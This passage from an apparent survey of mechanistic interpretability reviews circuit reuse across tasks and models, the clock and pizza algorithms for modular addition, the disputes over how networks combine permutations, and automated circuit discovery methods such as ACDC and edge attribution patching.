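### The indirect-object heads on a second task

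Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model uses its indirect-object heads for anything else. In their second task, the model is given a list of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of one of them. Each prompt starts with a worked example to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 Small did poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium and had to trace the indirect-object circuit again there. They found all the classes of head that Wang and colleagues had described.

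However, one class, the negative name-movers, behaved differently in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Small, these heads lower the logit of the correct name, but GPT-2 Medium's head 19.1 attends to the repeated name and lowers the logit of that wrong answer, which helps the model. Head 19.1 had the largest direct effect of any head. A researcher who recognised the type and assumed that it hurt performance, as it does in GPT-2 Small, would have made the first kind of error on the list, in which the matching head does a different job.

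The model begins and ends the coloured-objects task in much the same way as the indirect-object task. Induction and duplicate-token heads detect that "pencil" appears again in the question, and mover heads copy one of the colours to the output. In the middle step of the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. On coloured objects, the model instead uses heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, which carry information about the object being asked about to the final position, where it steers the movers towards an answer. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to the one in three expected from guessing among the listed colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers had no clear effect.

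Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the tracing and found that the two circuits shared 25 of their combined 32 heads, or 78%. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and one negative mover matter only for indirect objects, and three content gatherers matter only for colours. The catalogue from the indirect-object study would have included most of the heads for the colour task but left out the step that selects the answer.

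The inhibition heads are still active on coloured objects, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example. Patching them improved the logit difference by 1–3%, so they were slightly harmful. Someone searching for inhibition heads would find them in this model and could easily conclude, wrongly, that they help it solve the task.

GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that the model would do better if its inhibition heads worked as they do when it identifies indirect objects. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed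 only the negative mover.

The intervention required the researchers to know the right answer to every question, so it is not a practical repair. The gain from the negative mover is also unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The effect of the inhibition heads on later layers is better evidence. On questions that the model had already answered correctly, the intervention made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours and roughly tripled their average contribution to the right answer. The indirect-object circuit predicts both changes, so its account of how these heads interact also held on a task that nobody had used to find them.

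Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured-objects task because its strategy looked similar to that of the indirect-object task, so the 78% is not a reliable guide to the typical rate of reuse. The indirect-object circuit contained only 3 of the 18 components they found for completing a year with a later one, and 4 of the 16 for naming a country's capital. These figures divide by the size of one circuit. Dividing by the two combined, as the 78% does, would make the overlap smaller still. All four heads shared with the capitals circuit are movers, which handle the final step of producing an answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises a related problem about its own experiments, in which a set of heads chosen on symbolic prompts partly carried over to ordinary language. Both sets of prompts called for a yes or a no, so what carried over may be only the machinery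 for answering.

The two tasks may also share fewer heads as models grow. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task and found five in common in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL. Four of XL's top indirect-object heads still acted as movers on coloured objects, though they were not among the most important heads for that task. This preliminary check covered only the last step, but it suggests that larger models can reuse a role without relying on the same heads.

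### The same roles across training and size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for known types of attention head in Pythia, a family of models with 154 saved training snapshots per model. They used a fast gradient-based method to find circuits for four simple tasks in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, then scored the heads in those circuits with tests for the known types. Induction heads appeared soon after about 2 billion tokens of training in most of the models, and name-movers between 2 and 8 billion, at about the time the models learned the indirect-object task.

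The individual heads did not keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began acting as a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 5.9 stopped acting as a successor head, while head 11.0 became a stronger one. A successor head attends to a token such as "11" and makes "12" a more likely prediction. The model's performance did not fall with these changes. A list of head numbers from one snapshot could therefore be wrong for a later snapshot of the same model.

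Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed as well. For each step of the indirect-object circuit, they divided the effect of removing the catalogued heads by the effect of removing every head that could have contributed to that step. The ratios stayed fairly steady through training and were mostly above 50%. They were above 70% for the last step, which name-movers and copy-suppression heads carry out.

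This is a good way to look for mechanisms missing from the catalogue, because any large contribution from other heads would lower the ratio. But a ratio of 50% still leaves room for such mechanisms, since removing the catalogued heads then does only half the damage of removing everything. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit also lacked one catalogued type, duplicate-token heads, which larger models had. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the right name's score in GPT-2 Small, helped the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's score. The mechanism may well be the same in both families. In Pythia, earlier parts of the model already predict both names strongly, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often.

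Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks might allow a wider range of algorithms. Their models also shared one architecture and training set, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They measured it by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had only correlations, mainly that induction heads form during the same short period of training in which in-context learning appears. They called the case for large models preliminary and indirect.

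Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, given ten words, each followed by its opposite, the model should supply the opposite of an eleventh. Yin and Steinhardt tested two candidate mechanisms for this ability, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads are heads whose outputs encode the task itself. To find them, the researchers shuffle the answers in the prompt so that the examples are useless, then replace one head's output with its average over prompts with the correct answers. The head's score is the resulting rise in the model's output for the right answer.

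Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct but easy to confuse. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But in most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier studies had found. But in models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing only the top induction heads that were not also in the top 2% for function vectors reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy severely when they spared the top induction heads.

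On this evidence, induction heads are present in the larger models but are not the main cause of few-shot learning. The comparison slightly favored function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. They reduced this advantage by measuring accuracy on tasks they had not used to score the heads. The result does not overturn the findings on small models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two groups mattered about equally. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads had more effect than function-vector heads on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, though the gap narrowed with size.

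A search using the 2022 catalogue would not have identified function-vector heads, which researchers had not yet described, and might have mislabelled some of them as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that many future function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but note that this does not explain the function-vector heads that never scored high on induction.

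### Retraining as a diffusion model

Changing how a model is trained can alter its circuits even when its starting weights are the same. A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo compared two ordinary 7-billion-parameter models with diffusion models that other researchers had made by retraining them. For each task, they took the 1,000 most important connections in each model and measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either set. They also computed the average layer in which the important computation happens.

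| Task | Pair | Overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect objects | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
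| Filling a gap in a text | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Filling a gap in a text | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that Qwen2.5 and Dream share about 320 of their 1,000 connections for indirect objects. For Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, they share about 16. The 320 shared connections seem to matter, because removing them cut accuracy on indirect objects to 28.1%, while removing as many unshared ones left it at 92.4%.

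Kong, Lee and Jo conclude that retraining preserves circuits for tasks that a model can solve from the preceding text and reorganises them for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. Their layer results support this better than their overlap results. On Countdown and gap-filling, the computation moved to much earlier layers in both pairs of models, but the circuits of Qwen2.5 and Dream overlap more on gap-filling than on indirect objects. Retraining also changed the data and the way the models produce text, so the diffusion objective may not be the only cause of the shift. The study covers only examples that both models in a pair solved, which were about a fifth of the Countdown examples.

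Catalogued heads may be hard to recognise in another model even when the connections are preserved. In Qwen2.5, some of the most important components for identifying indirect objects point strongly towards people's names in the vocabulary. The corresponding components in Dream are less specific to names, so a test that looks for a few strong name-movers might miss them.

### When a finding in one model counts as evidence about another

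Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers need to settle what they mean by "the same" circuit before they extend a finding to a new model. He lists five respects in which parts of two models might correspond:

- function, or what the parts do;
- development, or when in training they appear;
- position, or which layers they occupy;
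- relations, or which other parts they work with;
- configuration, or where they lie in the space of possible weights.

Trott treats a match in function as the minimum for claiming that a catalogued head appears in another model. Agreement in the other respects can strengthen the claim but cannot replace a match in function. Matching head numbers count for very little, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The claim also needs to state which population of models it covers. Trott describes a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and a finding from one model might still hold when one of these changes but not when another does.

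Trott tested this on previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, with nine random starting points for each. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all of the models, after about 2 billion training tokens, but in different layers. Even among models of the smallest size, they formed in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, which he acknowledges is necessary but not sufficient to establish their function. His experiment therefore supports a claim about when an attention pattern forms in closely related models, but it does not meet his own minimum standard.

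By that standard, a high prefix-matching score in a new model is a reason to run further experiments. The researcher still has to show that the head's output has the expected effect, that removing the head harms the behaviour more than removing random heads does, and that other heads do not account for most of the effect. Merullo and colleagues came close to showing this for the mover and inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium, but by repeating most of the original tracing.

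Trott considers the objection that automated tools could make such extrapolation unnecessary by finding the circuit from scratch in each model. He replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the circuits resemble one another. That is true, but an auditor examining only one model would not need this comparison if the tools were reliable enough.

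## Arithmetic networks in which more than one algorithm fits

A proposed mechanism can pass a test and still be the wrong explanation, because a rival that nobody tried would also have passed. This is hard to notice in a language model, where nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Several groups have therefore studied small networks that do arithmetic, because they can run them on every possible input and the mathematics of the task is already known. Even so, they have attributed different algorithms to the same kind of network.

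### The clock

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 15 is 3, so 7 + 8 = 3 (mod 12). In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small transformer that does such sums by treating numbers as angles, a method now known as the clock. The method computes 7 + 8 (mod 12) in three steps.

1. Place each number on a circle. With 12 numbers, neighbours are 30° apart, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle.
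2. Add the angles. The total is 450°, or one full turn plus 90°. The network works with cosines and sines, so it uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of its distance from the total. The number 3 is at 90° and scores cos 0° = 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the far side of the circle, scores −1.

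For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the logit is

cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/p

where p is the number at which the sums wrap round and k is a whole number that sets the spacing on the circle. Networks usually use several circles with different values of k and add up the logits. The right answer gets the top score on every circle, while a wrong answer that does well on one tends to do badly on another.

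The second step multiplies a value from one input by a value from the other. A transformer can do this with its attention heads, because each head multiplies what it copies by an attention weight.

### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the clock algorithm. In the other, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, which removed the easy way to multiply. This network also arranged the numbers in circles but used them differently.

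The network averages the points for 7 and 8 instead of adding their angles. Their midpoint is at 225°, slightly inside the circle. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which again points to 3. The sum 1 + 2 is also 3, and its midpoint is at 45°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the method the pizza. The network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLUs, the units in its MLP layer, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave other numbers unchanged.

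The pizza's weakness is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two inputs move apart, which shrinks the logit:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Three sums on the 12-hour circle all have the answer 3, but the pizza is much less sure of some than of others.

| Inputs | Angle between them | Clock logit for 3 | Pizza logit for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 30° | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 and 9 | 90° | 1.00 | 0.71 |
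| 5 and 10 | 150° | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The method fails when the inputs are directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre. For example, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10 have different answers but the same midpoint. Using several circles helps, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues measured these differences in two ways. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the first input's embedding and in the second's. The pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings at the start, so the responses should match, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The average similarity was 99.37% in the network with fixed attention and 33.36% in the ordinary one. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with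 the same difference a − b, as a share of its variation over all pairs. A perfect pizza network would score 0. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one scored 0.85.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time in the pizza network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the network's logits, while the pizza formula explained about 99%. A researcher who had considered only the clock might have accepted 75% as a good fit with some noise.

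Zhong and colleagues also varied the attention gradually from fixed to ordinary. The clock algorithm replaced the pizza algorithm fairly abruptly, and wider networks needed more attention before this happened. However, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had cleanly circular embeddings, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. A search for only clocks and pizzas would therefore have left most of these networks unexplained.

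### Two readings of networks that combine permutations

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about a related task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and modular addition is another example. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to output the single rearrangement, ab, that has the same effect as doing both.

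Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks combine two rearrangements, a and b, using representation theory. A representation assigns each rearrangement a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. The logit for c is the trace of that last product (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when c is right. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

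The main network studied by Chughtai and colleagues used two representations. One records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other, called the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. Together, the traces predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard matrix of the product ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, even though that part made up only 11.3% of the variance in the relevant neurons. Removing the parts that matched a and b separately did no harm. Networks trained on six other groups showed the same pattern, although the representations they used varied between training runs.

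Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct input values, which corresponded to cosets. A coset is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the larger one. For instance, the rearrangements that move the first card to the fifth place form a coset of those that leave the fifth card where it is.

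On this account, each neuron checks whether the answer belongs to a particular coset, such as the set of rearrangements that put the first card fifth. Two successive rearrangements do this if the first moves the card to some place k and the second moves whatever is in place k to fifth place. Suppose a neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It takes the value of the place where the first rearrangement puts the card and subtracts the value of the place from which the second fills fifth place. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron does not fire. If they are places 2 and 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that puts the first card fifth. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative results. With 25 such checks, one for each card and place, the network can identify any rearrangement.

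Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. They also changed the networks in ways that should matter only if the neurons rely on cancellation. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

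They could also account for much of the evidence on the other side. In the standard representation, the trace of a rearrangement equals the number of cards it leaves in place, minus 1. The trace for a possible answer c is therefore the number of cards that c and the right answer put in the same place, minus 1. With five cards, the right answer matches on all five and has a trace of 4, and an answer with two cards swapped matches on three and has a trace of 2. A network that only counts matching cards will therefore produce logits that look exactly like traces of matrix products.

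### What the later work settled

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained another 100 networks on the five-card task and found both patterns in all of them. They explained this with a more specific structure, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For the standard representation, the set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and rearranging the cards rearranges the points in the same way. The weights of a typical neuron come from measuring these points along a fixed direction, so rearrangements that send a given point to the same place get the same weight. This produces cosets, and the weights still come from a single representation.

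To test their account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses an explanation of a network to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how much the real one can differ from it. By symmetry, the program needs to check the idealised network on only one input. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. With their account, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. With the coset account alone, it guaranteed 0% for every network, and the researchers could not get a useful guarantee from the representation account either.

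A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have translated it into a calculation too pessimistically. Their own account also gave a guarantee near 0% for roughly half of the networks they trained, and many of these did depart from it when inspected. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. Still, their results suggest that both earlier groups described individual neurons correctly but left out how the neurons work together.

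McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later tried to unify the clock and the pizza in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that both are versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way to find a number from its remainders. For example, to add 7 and 8 modulo 12, note that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and of 3 when divided by 4. The first remainder picks out the coset {0, 3, 6, 9} and the second picks out {3, 7, 11}. The answer is 3, the only number in both cosets.

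McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use this method literally. But the networks also used circles whose spacing did not divide evenly into the total, and the neurons on those circles behaved no differently, so they loosened the idea to approximate cosets, groups of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Several circles are enough to identify the answer, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of p. For sums modulo 59, by their formula, six randomly chosen circles have a 95% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by more than a tenth of its maximum score.

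McCracken and colleagues found neurons of the expected kind in the first layer of every architecture they trained. However, they labeled networks as clocks or pizzas by the attention setting used in training and did not measure which method each network had learned. Their result also does not remove the differences Zhong and colleagues measured, since a pizza is still unreliable when its inputs are nearly opposite. Whether clocks and pizzas are "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail an explanation has to include. On permutations, McCracken and colleagues side with Stander and colleagues but do not discuss the account that combines cosets with representations, so the dispute is not fully settled.

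### Counting the explanations that pass

Both disputes began with a few people's guesses, so they show little about how many other explanations would have fitted. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough that they could count the explanations that fit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

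The researchers first searched without specifying an algorithm in advance. They ran every possible subgraph as a network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check for "first but not second" or "second but not first". The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

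They also started from the algorithm, as a targeted search does, and tested two candidates with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. The researcher patches the neurons matched to one variable of the algorithm and checks whether the output changes as it would if that variable had changed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

These counts probably exaggerate the number of distinct explanations, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so it is an unusually weak test. But when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the open-ended search and from 8 to 3,700 in the targeted one. Choosing only the smallest circuits still left more than one. Training a network on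 several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction levelled off at about four gates.

The result of a targeted search also depends on the alignment map, the rule that translates the network's activations into the variables of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if this map is unrestricted. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can itself perform the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the network. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks encode features as directions. But the theory behind the test does not require linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit.

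Similar problems appear in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a search that penalises overlap between circuits and finds faithful circuits for the same task that share few connections. Ordinary search programs also return different circuits after minor changes that leave the task intact. One program gave more consistent results when it had to reproduce the model's whole output than when it only had to perform the task correctly. But reproducing the whole output also favours connections that have little to do with the task, so the added consistency is only partly reassuring. Conversely, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits for different tasks in Gemma-2 models shared 62–100% of their combined components under one method.

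### Ruling out rivals

An experiment separates two explanations only if they predict different results. Stander and colleagues ran careful interventions, and all the results agreed with the coset account. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network in which that account could not be true, the results went in the same direction. This control shows how much support a false explanation would have received. The comparison of the clock and pizza formulas similarly tested both on the same logits.

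A targeted search needs a comparable control for its alignment map. Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test harder to pass, but the result then depends on the network encoding its variables linearly. Researchers can at least fix the permitted maps before they see the results and use the same maps to test an algorithm they believe is wrong. If that algorithm fits nearly as well, the match is weak evidence for the hypothesized one.

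It is harder for a wrong explanation to predict new cases correctly by accident. Zhong and colleagues cut each of their networks down to a single circle and checked which sums it still got right. The pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Wu and colleagues also explained why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. By their account, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and at least 100 for the other. The same calculation correctly ranks all the representations of the five-card group by how often networks learn them, although Wu and colleagues did not design their account to predict this ranking.

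## Automated circuit discovery and the score that guides it

Tracing a circuit by hand is mostly a matter of running patching experiments, which a program can do unattended. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. The researcher picks a behaviour, with prompts and a metric, then decides which parts of the model to treat as units, and then patches repeatedly to remove the units that do not matter. The paper's program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the third step.

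The program can search without a proposed mechanism, so it could find one that nobody had thought of. But it needs a score to decide which connections to keep, and it returns whatever scores well.

### How ACDC works

The program starts from a graph of the model whose nodes are MLP layers and attention heads, often with each head's query, key and value as separate nodes. An edge joins two nodes if the earlier one's output can be part of the later one's input. For GPT-2 Small, this gives 32,923 edges.

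To judge a subgraph, ACDC runs it with every missing edge set to its value from an altered prompt, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P is the full model's distribution, Q is the subgraph's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree exactly. If the model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and the subgraph gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. The search then goes as follows.

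1. Start with the full graph and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next node and try removing one of the edges into it, by overwriting what that edge carries with its value from the altered prompt.
3. Measure the divergence again. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

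The program compares each new subgraph with the previous one, so small rises in divergence can add up. Fifty removals that each add 0.05 would all pass a threshold of 0.0575 but together raise the divergence by 2.5. The order of removal can also matter. On a small model that performs induction, Conmy and colleagues got better results when the program tried the heads in one order than in another.

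On the indirect-object task, a run with a threshold of 0.0575 took eight minutes on one GPU and kept nine attention heads, all of which belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### Grading against hand-found circuits

To grade the program, Conmy and colleagues treated circuits found by hand in earlier studies as the correct answers. They varied the threshold and recorded what share of the hand-found edges the program kept and what share of the other edges it kept by mistake. They then plotted one share against the other and used the area under the curve as the score. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

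"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with two older methods adapted to the task. One learns a mask over the model's components by gradient descent, and the other ranks components by their gradients. The paper also tests ACDC with each task's own metric in place of the KL divergence.

| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task's own metric | Learned mask, KL divergence | Gradient ranking, KL divergence |
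|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.693 |

ACDC's lead over other methods depends on using the KL divergence as the score. The task metrics are easier to exploit. When the search maximised the logit difference on the indirect-object task, some small circuits reached values over 15, while the full model scored about 4. These circuits are poor descriptions of the model because they score higher than it does.

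The best-known result is on greater-than, a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a year so that it is later than one given earlier. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had already derived by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. This precision is impressive, but ACDC found about a quarter of the 262 edges in the version of that circuit that Conmy and colleagues used. The result also comes from a single threshold and uses the task's own metric, which did poorly on greater-than over the whole range of thresholds (see the table).

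A deeper problem is that this kind of grading cannot reward the discovery of a new mechanism. Any edge outside the answer key counts as a mistake, whether the program made it up or the earlier researchers overlooked it. A program that matched the answer key exactly, including the researchers' oversights, would get full marks. Conmy and colleagues admit that the hand-found circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

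The original docstring circuit included heads 0.2 and 0.4, which do not matter on the prompts in question, and omitted head 1.0, which its discoverers later added to improve the circuit's performance. ACDC left out the first two heads and included the third. Grading ACDC strictly against the original eight heads would lower its score for both corrections.

Compiled transformers avoid the problem because researchers build them from known code. ACDC recovered the circuits of two such models perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. When it replaced them with activations from altered prompts, as it does on language models, the areas under the curve fell to 0.679 and 0.200.

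Conmy and colleagues also ran the search on a network whose weights they had shuffled so that it could no longer do the task. If a method still finds a good circuit there, the circuit is spurious. The two older methods found such circuits to some extent, especially when they replaced activations with zeros, and ACDC was less prone to doing so. This control doesn't require knowing the correct circuit, which makes it more useful for an unfamiliar behaviour, but it only shows that a method responds to something the model has learned.

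### Estimating a patch from a gradient

ACDC runs the model separately for every edge, which becomes impractical as models grow. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. Neel Nanda proposed it, and in 2023 Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy applied it to edges, calling it edge attribution patching (EAP).

The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line near a known point. Let L be the metric and let e be what an edge carries. Patching the edge changes e from its clean value to its altered value. In the form that Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give it,

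L(altered e) ≈ L(clean e) + (altered e − clean e) · ∂L/∂e

where the slope ∂L/∂e is measured on the clean run. The edge's score is the last term, the distance that e moves multiplied by the slope. Two forward passes supply the clean and altered values of every edge at once, and one backward pass supplies every slope. The program then sorts the edges by score and keeps the top ones.

The approximation fails when the slope changes between the clean and altered values. Suppose the metric equals e², with e = 3 on the clean prompt and e = 1 on the altered one. The true effect of the patch is 1 − 9 = −8. The slope at e = 3 is 6, so attribution patching estimates the effect as (1 − 3) × 6 = −12.

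Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the slope at several points. Between 3 and 1 the average slope of e² is 4, so the estimate becomes (1 − 3) × 4 = −8, the correct value. EAP-IG applies this idea to edges in two versions. The input version moves the model's input in steps from the clean prompt to the altered one and averages the slopes at those steps. The activation version takes the steps in the internal activations instead, layer by layer. With the usual five steps, the input version takes roughly five times as much compute as plain EAP, and the activation version's compute also grows with the number of layers. Neither version is exact in a real network, where many activations change at once and five points may not be enough.

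Atkinson and Prakash report that plain EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on three tasks, even though its scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects. Inaccurate scores can evidently still produce a useful ranking. Atkinson and Prakash also note that running EAP first and then ACDC on what remained did better still.

### What one-at-a-time removal misses

All of these methods have trouble with redundant parts, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. For example, suppose a model outputs max(a, b), where one head supplies a and another supplies b. Both values are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one.

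| Patched | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | max(1, 1) = 1 | none |
| a | max(0, 1) = 1 | 0 |
| b | max(1, 0) = 1 | 0 |
| a and b | max(0, 0) = 0 | −1 |

A researcher who patches one head at a time in the intact model concludes that neither a nor b matters. ACDC does a little better because its removals accumulate. If it removes a first, the output doesn't change, so it leaves a out. Removing b as well then drops the output to 0, so ACDC keeps b. If it starts with b, it keeps a instead. Either way, the circuit it returns reproduces the output perfectly but contains only half of the mechanism.

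Gradients give a different answer. When a and b can only be 0 or 1, a network can build this function out of a ReLU:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

At a = b = 1 the output is flat, so both slopes are zero and plain attribution patching gives both heads a score of zero. Averaging can help because it also measures the slope at intermediate values. If a and b fall from 1 to 0 together, the output stays at 1 for the first half of the path, then falls with a slope of 1 in each input. The average slope is 0.5, so each head scores −0.5 and the two scores add up to the full effect of −1. This result depends on both inputs falling at the same rate, which isn't guaranteed in a real network.

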